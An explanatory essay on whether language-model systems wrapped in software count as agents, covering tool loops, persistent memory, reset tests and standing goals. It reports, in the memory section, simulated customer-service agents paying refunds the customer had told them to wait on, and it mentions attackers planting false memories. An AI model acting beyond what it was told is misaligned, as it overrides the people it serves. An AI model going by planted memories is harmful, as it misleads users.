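# Agents and functions wrapped around a model: persistent state, standing goals, task backlogs and self-assessment

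## Models, wrappers and the older question of agents and programs

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated research tools all run on such models, and companies sell many of these products as "agents". The network only produces text, and ordinary software around it runs the searches, saves the files and sends the messages. Whether the two together make an agent depends on what that software does and how one defines an agent. In the 1990s, computer scientists were already arguing over the definition and whether it covered programs such as mail filters and spell checkers.

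### What happens in one call

A call is one use of a model, with one input and one output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Software first turns the input text into tokens, which are whole numbers that index entries in the model's vocabulary (typically words or parts of words). The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. It then turns the new tokens back into text.

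In symbols, the output Y is a draw from P_θ(Y | C), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and C is the context, all the text the model receives in that call. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent software, and treat C as something that software assembles from instructions, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, earlier results and the current question. If θ stays the same, a model that answers differently on Monday and Tuesday either received a different context or had a different random draw.

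The context window is the maximum size of the context, counting input and output together. Engineers have a reason to leave information out even when there is room. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that models recall information from their context less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless software sends it again. OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The programmer sends three lines in a single request, which are the opening "knock knock", the reply asking who is there, and the word "Orange". The reply is labelled as the model's own, but the programmer typed it. The model can still continue the joke, because it receives invented and real history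 in the same form. In long chats, the software likewise resends the whole history with each new message. OpenAI also offers to store the history on its own servers, but it still bills the old messages as input every time.

### Why the weights stay fixed

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers gather feedback and train new versions in separate rounds, but the deployed version learns nothing from those rounds.

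Neural networks could in principle update their weights after every conversation, but there are practical obstacles. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, name three: the computing infrastructure for training, the risk that new training overwrites old abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for each update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks the checks as a bigger obstacle than the computing expense. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, these records no longer describe the model in use.

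Some developers already stretch the rule that a deployed model's weights stay fixed. The coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues went much further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs, and told it to improve itself without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit and left the weights unchanged. Even in this experiment, the weights of the model doing the editing stayed fixed throughout the session, and each edit affected only the test runs until the session ended. Fixed weights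 are therefore a convention of deployment, which nearly all products still follow.

### Wrappers, tool loops and sessions

The wrapper is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's context, runs its tools and stores its files. Engineers also call it a harness or a scaffold. Guo and colleagues divide its work into six jobs: presenting observations to the model, managing the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or restricting what happens. In their view, an agent built on a language model always consists of both the model and the harness.

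Among other things, the wrapper makes tools available. A tool is a function such as a web search or a command that edits a file. The model cannot operate one directly. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. What it produces is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Other software then runs the operation. A tool loop strings such steps together:

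1. The wrapper sends the model a context with the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. If there is a tool call, the wrapper runs the operation.
4. The wrapper adds the call and its result to the context and calls the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call, or until the wrapper reaches a limit.

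In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model outputs a request to print the file. Codex prints it, adds the contents to the model's previous input, and calls the model again with this longer input. One user request may lead to hundreds of such rounds. When the context is about to exceed the context window, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues.

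A wrapper can also run a workflow, a sequence of steps that a programmer fixed in advance. In a tool loop, by contrast, the model's output determines what happens next. The same model can be used in either.

A session is one conversation or run, from the first request until the software discards its context. Wilf-Townsend points out that the model retains nothing from a session once it ends. Each session of Claude Code, a coding tool, "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic, and any information from earlier sessions comes from files that the wrapper loads at the start. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" for a permanent log of events that is stored outside the context window and survives a crash. Under the narrower definition above, a session leaves that log behind.

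Such leftovers can matter a great deal. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory software they tested, had models serve simulated bank customers and write a short rule into a searchable store after each conversation. When the model also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same model without the store. Each task came up four times, so part of the gain came from remembering the answer. The entire gain came through text in the model's context, without any change to its weights.

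### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Software agents were also popular in the 1990s, and the people who built them were often asked how an agent differed from a computer program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions from researchers and companies and found no general agreement. They also cited the FAQ of a software agents mailing list, which deliberately left the term undefined. The broadest definition, from a leading textbook, covered anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input is perceiving and producing output is acting, every program is an agent.

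Their own definition is narrower. An autonomous agent is a system that belongs to an environment and can sense it. It acts over time to further an agenda of its own, and its actions influence what it senses later. Goals that a designer built in count as the agent's own. A system is an agent only relative to some environment, so a robot whose only sense is vision stops being an agent in the dark.

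A payroll program shows what the definition excludes. Franklin and Graesser allow that one could say it senses the world through its input and acts on the world through its output. But its output does not normally affect what it senses later. The payments it issues in March do not change the hours that someone enters in April. It also fails to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". When discussing someone else's definition, Franklin and Graesser ask what would follow if a payroll program called itself on a certain day of the month, but they do not answer the question. By their own tests, a timer could at most fix the second failure, because the program's output would still not affect its later input.

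An ordinary spell checker, run on a finished document, fails for the same reasons. Franklin and Graesser think that one which "watched as I typed and corrected on the fly" might well be an agent. They give no further argument, but it passes their two tests because it keeps running for as long as the person writes, and each correction changes the text it reads next. Both versions do the same job and may use the same dictionary, so a program's job doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

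The definition also includes the thermostat. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next, and it keeps doing this to maintain a setting that somebody chose. Franklin and Graesser accept this result ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"), though many readers would count it as a refutation, and they put bacteria in the same class. They admit that the class is too large to be of much use on its own, so they define narrower kinds of agent within it by adding properties such as learning, planning or communicating with others, much as mathematicians define a general kind of space and then study special cases. They also expect any such definition to fail in some borderline cases.

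It is a reasonable reply, and it means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how it is connected to its surroundings, not on how clever it is. A thermostat therefore meets the definition, while a model that drafts a competent legal brief in a single call does not.

### A literature assistant in four stages

Suppose a doctor asks a scientific literature assistant whether vitamin D supplements prevent falls in older people. Engineers could build that assistant in at least four ways, all around the same model.

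At stage 1 the assistant calls the model once. The doctor's question goes into the context, and the model answers from what it learned in training. It cannot consider a trial that appeared after its training, and it may cite papers that do not exist.

Stage 2 adds a fixed search. The wrapper sends the doctor's question to a database of papers, copies the ten best matches into the context and calls the model once. This is a workflow and a simple case of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the model before it answers. If the search returns the wrong papers, the model cannot request others. By Franklin and Graesser's tests, stages 1 and 2 are both programs rather than agents, like the payroll program, because each runs once and does not affect its own later input.

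At stage 3 the wrapper runs a tool loop. The model receives a search tool and a tool for opening papers. It might search broadly, find that the trials used very different doses, search again for high-dose trials only, open two of them, and write its answer. Its requests determine what it reads next, so this version passes the test that the payroll program fails most clearly. The requirement to act over time is harder to apply. Franklin and Graesser say that a software agent, once started, "typically runs until it decides not to", which describes a tool loop fairly well. But they also describe a group of scheduling programs that come together to arrange one meeting and then disperse, and they say the group is not an agent because it does not persist. In a sense, the stage 3 assistant does not persist either, since it starts from nothing when the doctor comes back a week later with a related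 question.

Stage 4 is a system that keeps a review of the vitamin D evidence up to date for many months. A timer starts it every week, and it reads its notes from the week before and a standing instruction to keep the review current. It then works through a list of pending jobs, some of which it added itself, such as obtaining the full text of a Norwegian trial or rechecking a table of doses. From time to time it compares the review with new search results, looks for studies it has missed, and updates its list accordingly. The timer resembles the payroll program that calls itself once a month, but this system also reads its own notes and the edited review the following week.

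Four things distinguish this last version from a tool loop that answers and stops, and each might be what makes a system an agent. Persistent state is information that outlasts a session and affects what the system does later. A standing goal is an aim that lasts across sessions until the system achieves it or finds it impossible, or until someone withdraws it. A backlog is a stored set of pending tasks that the system itself adds, orders and removes. Self-assessment is the system's judgement of its own ability, progress or output, which it uses to decide what to do next.

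Nothing so far settles whether an agent must have all, some or none of these features. The thermostat meets the 1996 definition of an agent, although it has no task backlog. Its temperature setting could count as a standing goal, and its comparison of the room with that setting could count as a judgement of progress, depending on how strictly one reads the terms.

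## Functions, memory and state that lasts across sessions

In the standard theory, every agent is a function, including agents with memory. Persistent state makes agents seem different from functions because a function always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a system that kept notes last week may answer the same question differently today.

### Agents as functions of their history

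Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose broad definition of an agent Franklin and Graesser rejected, builds its account on the agent function. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines this function as a mapping from percept sequences to actions, where a percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. A table lists the action "suck" for the single percept "A, dirty" and, in a later row, for the sequence "A, clean" then "A, dirty". A complete table would specify what the cleaner does after every possible history.

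Russell and Norvig distinguish the function from the agent program, the software that implements it on a machine. Russell and Subramanian make the same distinction in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and call the function "an entirely abstract entity". The program receives only the current percept, so it has to store earlier percepts if its actions should depend on them.

A program with stored state and a function of the whole history can always produce the same behaviour. Write o(t) for the observation at step t, a(t) for the action and s(t) for the stored state. The program has a rule u for updating its state and a rule g for choosing an action:

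s(t+1) = u(s(t), o(t))
a(t) = g(s(t), o(t))

If it always starts from the same state s(0), substitution gives

a(0) = g(s(0), o(0))
a(1) = g(u(s(0), o(0)), o(1))
a(2) = g(u(u(s(0), o(0)), o(1)), o(2))

and so on. Since s(0) is a constant, only the observations vary on the right-hand side, and each action is a function of all observations so far. The converse is easier. Take any function of the history, let the state be the list of past observations, let u add the newest observation to the list, and let g apply the function to the result.

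*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives a version in which the agent may also choose actions at random. The history must then include past actions, because they can no longer be worked out from the observations alone. The paper also requires the set of states to be finite, as it is in any real computer, so the agent cannot compute some functions of history. For example, no machine with a fixed number of states can report indefinitely whether warm readings have outnumbered cold ones, because the difference can grow without limit.

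The objection is therefore correct, but it does not show that memory is irrelevant. It treats the entire past as one large input and leaves open where that input comes from.

### One bit of memory in a thermostat

A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has warmed up from 18 and off if it has cooled down from 22. No rule that uses only the present reading can reproduce this, because the same reading can require different outputs. Adding one stored bit that records whether the heating is on is enough.

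A lookup table could do the same job without that bit. Suppose the thermometer reports one of ten values, from 15 to 24 degrees. After 20 readings there are 10^20 possible histories, and the table needs an entry for each. At one bit per entry, that comes to 12.5 billion gigabytes. With the stored bit, the program has only 2 × 10 = 20 cases to cover. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would need at least 10^150 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their program for using such a table also has to keep the complete percept sequence in memory to find the right row, so the table doesn't save any memory.

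A little memory can also help a very simple machine. Russell and Norvig remove the vacuum cleaner's location sensor, so that on a clean square it perceives only "clean". If it starts in the left-hand square and follows the rule "if clean, move left", it stays there forever. If it chooses its direction by coin toss, it reaches the other square in two moves on average. With one bit to record its last move, it could alternate between left and right and get there in two moves at most.

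Abel and colleagues measure this by the smallest number of states that can produce an agent's behaviour in a given environment. The thermostat needs two states, but in a room that always stays between 19 and 21 degrees it would need only one, since it would never switch.

Calling a system a function doesn't specify whether its output depends on earlier inputs, or who or what keeps the record of them. A pocket calculator without a memory key uses only the present input. The thermostat stores one bit that depends on earlier temperatures. A lookup table could make the same decisions if a householder gave it every temperature since October, but then the householder would be keeping the record.

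### Where a language model's past is kept

A single call to a language model is like a query to that table. In a chat, the application supplies the history by resending the transcript, so the user types only the newest message and the product appears to have a memory. Within that session, it is fair to say that it does. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives a finite window of past observations and actions as a simple example of agent state, and a transcript cut to fit the context window is very similar.

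The key-value cache holds intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token of text. The server may store them so that it does not have to repeat the work when the same text returns with a new message at the end. Deleting the cache makes the next reply take longer but does not change its probabilities, apart from rounding errors, so the cache is not another kind of memory, though it is easily mistaken for one.

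Information from the past can reach a later output from four places.

| Place | What changes it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | When the developer replaces the model |
| Context | Each message and tool result | When the session ends |
| Stored notes | The wrapper, often at the model's request | When someone deletes or overwrites them |
| The outside world | The system's actions and much else | Sometimes never, as with a sent email |

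For most products, only the last two change between one session and the next. *RPMem* (2026) describes an exception, a memory that carries information about a user across sessions in numerical parameters instead of text. On a test of such memory with five models, it scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than the better of two alternatives, an empty context and a context holding the full history. But such a memory is hard to edit. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that one cannot delete a fact from a weight matrix the way one can delete a row from a database.

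Systems outside an agent can carry information between sessions without anyone intending it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested simulated customer-service agents on refunds that a customer had agreed to in an earlier session. In early runs, some agents paid the refund immediately, although the customer had told them to wait. The refund was therefore already in the database when the later session began, and the scoring program counted a success that did not depend on memory. Mishra and Mishra then changed the scoring to count only refunds made during the later session.

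A system has persistent state, as defined here, if it keeps information and that information affects what it does later. Other traces it leaves in the world, such as the dents made by a hammer, do not count. Ding and colleagues use similar conditions to define an always-on agent. It must have a lasting identity and durable state of its own that it can change, and it must use that state in later actions. Notes that it writes but never reads do not count. A program that runs for only a minute each day therefore qualifies if it picks up its old notes. Running without pause is not enough if the program clears everything between requests.

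### A reset test

This definition suggests an experiment:

1. End the session, then give the system a new input x many times with its store intact, restoring the store after each run in case the run changed it.
2. Wipe the store, leave everything else as it was, and give the same input equally often.
3. Compare the two distributions of actions, P(a | x, store) and P(a | x, empty store).

A store holds persistent state if deleting it changes the distribution of outputs for some input. Testing this requires repeated runs with and without the store, because a model's output is partly random and two single runs could differ by chance. Deleting a key-value cache doesn't change the distribution, but deleting the weekly notes of the literature assistant at stage 4 probably changes it a lot.

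Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, run almost exactly this test on one note at a time. Their system plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and writes a note about each decision that seems to have mattered. They then replay the decision with and without the note in an otherwise identical context. To compare the action distributions P and Q, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

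JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is calculated from it and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a note raises the probability of one of two possible actions from 50% to 75%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.05.

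Most of the 2,785 notes scored close to zero, meaning they would hardly have changed the decisions they came from, even though the model had chosen those decisions as important and written the notes itself. The comparison covered only the type of action, such as "take" or "open", so it could miss a change of object.

Some of the notes that had an effect made a failed action more likely. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots. Its experiments keep the current input fixed and replace only the stored history, sometimes with history from a different episode. A harmful effect counts as much as a useful one when deciding whether a system has persistent state.

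A negative result is harder to interpret. Many systems search their notes and load only the best matches. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that if the search never fetches a note, the runs with and without it are identical, however useful the note might be elsewhere. A note about a missing Norwegian trial may not help with a question about doses but may help a great deal with one about gaps in the review, so a tester needs varied inputs. A difference that is not statistically significant may also still be real. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which the tester sets the largest effect that would count as negligible and checks whether the range of uncertainty around the measured effect stays within that limit.

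*Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) reduces the noise by using the same random draws in both sets of runs. It also warns that restoring an earlier state of the memory cannot undo effects the system has already had on the outside world. For example, wiping an assistant's notes will not stop the Norwegian researchers from replying to an email it has already sent.

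### Kagan and colleagues' three classes

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that memory is not enough. They sort systems into three classes by how the input I becomes the output R, with ε standing for random noise:

- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by a factor α, which may drift over time but never depends on the input. It has no memory. A simple resistor is an example.
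- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed transformation T reshapes the input, and an internal state can carry traces of earlier inputs. One example is the ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it in the past.
- **Class III:** R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). The transformation itself changes in response to the system's own output. Their examples include biological neural networks and recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their output back in at the next step.

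On their account only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class does not make something an agent.

Thermostats show how hard the classes are to apply. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but bang-bang control is the engineering term for switching between fully on and fully off. The thermostat with one stored bit should be in Class II, since its output at 20 degrees depends on the past. Kagan and colleagues simulate their Class I thermostat as a device that follows a regular on-off signal regardless of its input, which makes it more like a timer.

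A model with fixed weights and editable notes could belong in Class II or Class III. Its output can be written as f(I_t, m_t), where f is the model and wrapper and m_t is the notes at time t. If the notes are an internal state, f never changes and the system belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ideal memristor this way, since its response depends on its past while the law behind it stays fixed. But T_t could also be the whole mapping from questions to answers, given the current notes. The system's own output then changes that mapping whenever the model writes a new note, as the formula for Class III requires. The paper puts recurrent networks in Class III, and a trained recurrent network also has fixed weights and a changing internal state.

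Both descriptions are correct because of the equivalence described at the start of this section. As Abel and colleagues note, one can always treat a rule that changes an agent's policy as part of the rule that updates its state. The border between Classes II and III then depends on which quantities one calls parameters and which state. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be an objective feature of a system and reject the view that it depends on an observer's frame of reference.

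Their measurements are more useful than the borderline. They drive each device with a repeating signal and plot output against input. The memristor traces the same loop each time, while the adaptive device's loop gradually shifts. One could test a note-keeping model similarly by asking it the same question every week and checking whether its answers settle or keep changing.

### From paging to plain files

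The first well-known agents built on language models were called agents even though they had little persistent state. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI as largely stateless because their behavior depended on the prompt and a limited context window.

MemGPT, a system that Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, borrowed a solution from operating systems. A computer can run programs that need more memory than it has by moving blocks of data, called pages, between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory:

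1. The context holds a small working set of information, and a larger store outside it holds the rest.
2. As the context fills up, older material moves out to the store.
3. When the model needs something from the store, it outputs a tool call.
4. The wrapper runs the search and copies the result into the context.
5. A later session starts with a new context but can search the same store.

Ding and colleagues criticise MemGPT for having no principled rule, beyond recency and available space, for what should move in or out.

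More recent systems often store memory in ordinary files. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a folder and the standard commands for reading and writing files. One of their environments is a shopping task spread over six sessions. The software clears the transcript between sessions, and the model updates a file called CONTINUATION.md beforehand and reads it back afterwards. Across four environments, the model completed 17.4% of tasks before reinforcement learning on such tasks and 54.4% after it.

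The training also taught the model to shop, write code and do research, so that increase doesn't measure the value of the notes. Luo and colleagues also counted how often the model saved information beyond the required update of CONTINUATION.md, then later read it back and used it. It did so in 8% of task attempts in the first quarter of training and 21% in the last.

### The same tasks with and without memory

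Mishra and Mishra compare systems with and without memory that lasts across sessions. Each session has a simulated user, a set of tools and a database. In one session the user mentions a fact, such as the size of an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later session the agent needs that fact to choose the right action. A program checks beforehand that the fact appears nowhere in the later session's input or the initial database. Tasks that can be solved within a single session serve as a control. The study covers 23,440 sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and cost $42.57 in model fees.

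In the first round of experiments, agents without memory solved 83–100% of the independent tasks but none of those that depended on an earlier session. The zero is partly by design, because the check was meant to remove every other way of getting the fact. It does confirm that the tasks were hard only because the agents lacked information. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are far stronger than the main test models, also scored zero without memory in a smaller trial. On the simplest dependent tasks, agents with memory succeeded 55–100% of the time, depending on the memory design and the subject.

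The designs differed most when a fact had changed between sessions, for example when the customer had renegotiated the refund. Three main models each worked through these tasks in three subject areas:

| Memory design | Success on changed facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0–5% |
| Search over stored records | 30–95% |
| Table of facts, overwritten when they change | 70–100% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 80–100% |
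| Full transcript of earlier sessions | 100% |

The search often returned the old value and the new one together, without indicating which was current. The full transcript did best, as expected from the equivalence between stored state and history, because a model that receives the whole history needs no state of its own. But on simple customer-support tasks, the full transcript cost 2.7 times as much per session as no memory, while the table of facts cost 1.4 times as much. This gap is far smaller than the one between the thermostat's bit and its lookup table, but it has the same cause and grows as the history gets longer.

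The agent did not always use a fact that was in its context. In one set of tests with changed facts, the search returned the correct current value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with the full transcript, because it sometimes quoted the remembered refund but declined to pay it, noting that the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. Mishra and Mishra think this may be the right behaviour for a real company, since a fraudster could plant a false agreement in the same way.

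Too much trust in old records also causes errors. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 161 service tasks that span several sessions. The agents tended to assume that what they knew from earlier sessions still held, and they skipped steps such as looking up a customer's current membership status. The study didn't test the agents without memory, so it can't show how often old records did more harm than good. Yin and colleagues did make that comparison in ALFWorld, where a mid-sized model completed 46% of tasks without memory, 13% with Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 67% with Reflexion, which stores lessons from past attempts. Attackers can exploit the influence of persistent state by planting false memories.

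### A web shop and a man with amnesia

A program can change its behaviour across sessions without being an agent. An ordinary web shop passes the reset test because it keeps baskets, addresses and order histories for years, and wiping the database changes what a click on "checkout" does. Hardly anyone would call the shop an agent. Someone who follows Franklin and Graesser might hesitate to rule it out, since the pages it displays influence the clicks it receives next, but that would be equally true if the shop saved nothing between sessions.

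Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists persistence as one of four properties of agentic systems but concedes that long-running services have always had it. Foster also considers Kubernetes operators, programs that keep a group of servers in a specified condition. They run for months and respond to deviations without being asked, but a developer decided in advance how they should respond to each kind. According to Foster, agentic systems differ because they work out a course of action while running.

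Human amnesia suggests that an agent does not need persistent state. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he lost the ability to form most kinds of lasting new memories. He was clearly still an agent. He could hold a conversation and solve crossword puzzles, and if he went to the kitchen because he was thirsty, he acted for a reason, even if he could not recall it an hour later.

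The case proves less than it might seem to, because Molaison had not lost his whole past. He kept his language, his habits and many memories from before the operation, and he could learn new movements through practice he didn't remember. But he could not acquire most kinds of new knowledge. A model with fixed weights and no notes is in a roughly similar position. It learned a great deal long ago, has a working memory that lasts for one session, and keeps nothing new afterwards. Its lack of new memories is not enough to rule out that it acts for reasons, though whether it does is a separate question.

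Projects that take longer than a session suffer when an assistant cannot form new memories. The stage 3 literature assistant can answer a question about vitamin D competently but cannot keep a review up to date, because it would start from the beginning each week. A person with amnesia can partly work around this problem by keeping a notebook, and engineers have given the stage 4 assistant one too.

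### Whether the notes belong to the system

People may disagree about whether a model that reads a file remembers anything or only uses a tool. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses a very similar case. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook and sets off. Inga, who doesn't have the disease, goes there from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her, and where the information is stored makes no difference.

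Clark and Chalmers don't count every book a person might consult as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he uses it constantly, can easily access it, and trusts what he reads in it without checking. A possible fourth condition is that he accepted the information earlier and wrote it down for that reason, but they are unsure whether this is necessary.

A notes file that the wrapper loads at the start of every session meets the first two conditions well, and a large store that it searches only now and then meets them less well. Models vary a lot in how much they trust what is stored. The agents in *MOMENTO* relied on their records too readily, while Opus 4.8 examined where a remembered refund had come from and refused to act on it. Notes may meet the fourth condition only in part, because the model may have written some of them while a user or programmer wrote others.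 The database of medical papers that the literature assistant searches fails this condition completely, and it would be odd to call it the assistant's memory. Ding and colleagues draw a similar line between a collection that other people maintain and a store that the system fills from its own experience.

Adams and Aizawa, two critics of the extended mind, reply that relying on an object does not make it part of one's mind, however close the connection. This objection is serious in Otto's case, because the notebook lies outside his brain and skin. It has less force for software. The model alone does not contain the file, but the product includes both the model and its wrapper, and one of the wrapper's jobs is to store files. The notes are therefore part of the product's state, whether or not anything in it counts as a mind.

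Otto went to 53rd Street because he wanted to see the exhibition. Even if the notebook is part of his memory, it does not explain why he went out, since he could keep thousands of addresses in it for years without visiting any of them.

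## Standing goals and how to test for them

Otto's wish to see the exhibition ended with the visit, but the literature assistant at stage 4 has an instruction that lasts for months. It seems natural to call keeping the review current its goal, though people use that word for several different things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Five meanings of "goal"

| Meaning | Example | What ends it |
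|---|---|---|
| Request in a prompt | The doctor asks whether vitamin D prevents falls | An answer |
| Aim of one run | Find and read the high-dose trials | The end of the session |
| Standing goal | Keep the review current | Success, impossibility or withdrawal |
| Training objective | Produce text that graders score highly | The end of training |
| Attributed aim | An observer says the assistant "prefers large trials" | A better explanation |

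A request often sets the aim of a run, but that aim does not always persist after the reply. A system has a standing goal only if it carries the user's intent forward in full until someone revises or revokes it. *How Systems Treat Intent*, a taxonomy from 2026, distinguishes this from keeping no record of the intent beyond the current turn and from keeping a record that gradually loses influence.

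The training objective is not the same thing as a goal of the finished model, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers adjust the weights during training so that outputs score well, but nothing computes that score when the doctor asks a question a year later. The model keeps the dispositions that training produced, much as a dog that earned biscuits for sitting may keep sitting after the biscuits stop.

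Attributing a goal to something is a way of describing it, and some of these descriptions are poor. For example, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly.

### Goals to finish and conditions to keep up

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides goals into transient and invariant ones. A transient goal has a target, such as charging a battery to 80%, and the agent can set the goal aside once it reaches the target. An invariant goal is a condition that must always hold, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a bank balance positive. An autonomous car needs both kinds, because a car that only had to avoid collisions could satisfy that goal by staying parked.

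This distinction does not depend on how long a goal lasts. Obtaining the full text of the Norwegian trial is a goal the literature assistant can finish, but it may take four months of emails over many sessions. A five-dollar spending limit on a single question is a condition to keep up, yet it expires with the run. Standing goals can be of either kind. A condition to keep up has no moment of success, so it ends only when someone withdraws it or it becomes impossible to meet.

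Standing goals can also conflict with requests. A trained guide dog refuses to step forward when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to. Such conflicts are useful evidence of a standing goal, because a dog that only followed orders would step into the road. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the guide dog as a model for software and robots, and holds that every agent has a "persistent mission" beyond its immediate orders. However, having a mission in this sense is a very modest requirement, since Mirsky's scale assumes one at every level of autonomy above zero, and its example for level one is a grammar checker that suggests corrections.

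### When an agent may drop a goal

A goal that vanished at the first difficulty would hardly be a standing one. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, therefore defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent can give a goal up. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

1. it believes that p is not true now;
2. it has the goal that p will be true later;
3. it will keep this goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true.

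An agent that drops its goals only for the two reasons in the third condition is "fanatically" committed, a term Rao and Georgeff (1991) repeat in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Cohen and Levesque also describe a relativized commitment, which depends on a further condition q, such as somebody still wanting the result. The agent may then also drop p if it comes to believe that q is false. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises the account for not analysing these other reasons for dropping a goal.

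Suppose the literature assistant decides in week 3 to obtain the Norwegian trial. In week 5 a library request fails, but other routes remain, so a committed assistant tries again. In week 9 the publisher replies that no copy survives, so the assistant may stop. If the doctor had written in week 6 that she no longer needed the trial, a fanatically committed assistant would have kept trying, but one committed relative to her wishes would have stopped. A standing goal, as defined here, ends when someone withdraws it, so it is closer to relativized commitment.

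The conditions depend on what the assistant believes, even if the belief is false. If it downloads the abstract and mistakes it for the full paper, it can drop the goal without violating the definition. For software, "belief" can loosely mean whatever record of the world the system acts on.

The instruction to keep the review current fits the definition less well. The first condition fails in any week when the review is up to date, so the assistant loses the persistent goal whenever it has done its job. Restating p as "the review stays current until December" would prevent p from being true before December, but a single late week would make p impossible, and the assistant could then abandon the review for good.

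It works better to treat the instruction as a policy that produces a new persistent goal whenever a new trial appears. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work Cohen and Levesque formalized, allowed for intentions like this, which govern recurring situations indefinitely. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly describes a standing commitment as dormant, pressing or active. The assistant's commitment is dormant in a week without new trials, pressing when a trial has appeared but no run is dealing with it yet, and active during the run that does.

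### Where a system keeps its goal

The model keeps nothing between runs, so a standing goal has to be stored somewhere. It can be in the system prompt, which is the instructions that the wrapper puts at the start of the context in every call, or in a file that the wrapper or the model opens at the start of a session. Training can also leave dispositions in the weights, such as a tendency to write secure code even when nobody asks for it.

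The model is more likely to lose a goal that someone mentions only once in a long conversation. Many wrappers, like Codex, use a process called compaction to replace a history that grows too long with a shorter version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model then receives only the shorter version, so it loses any instruction left out.

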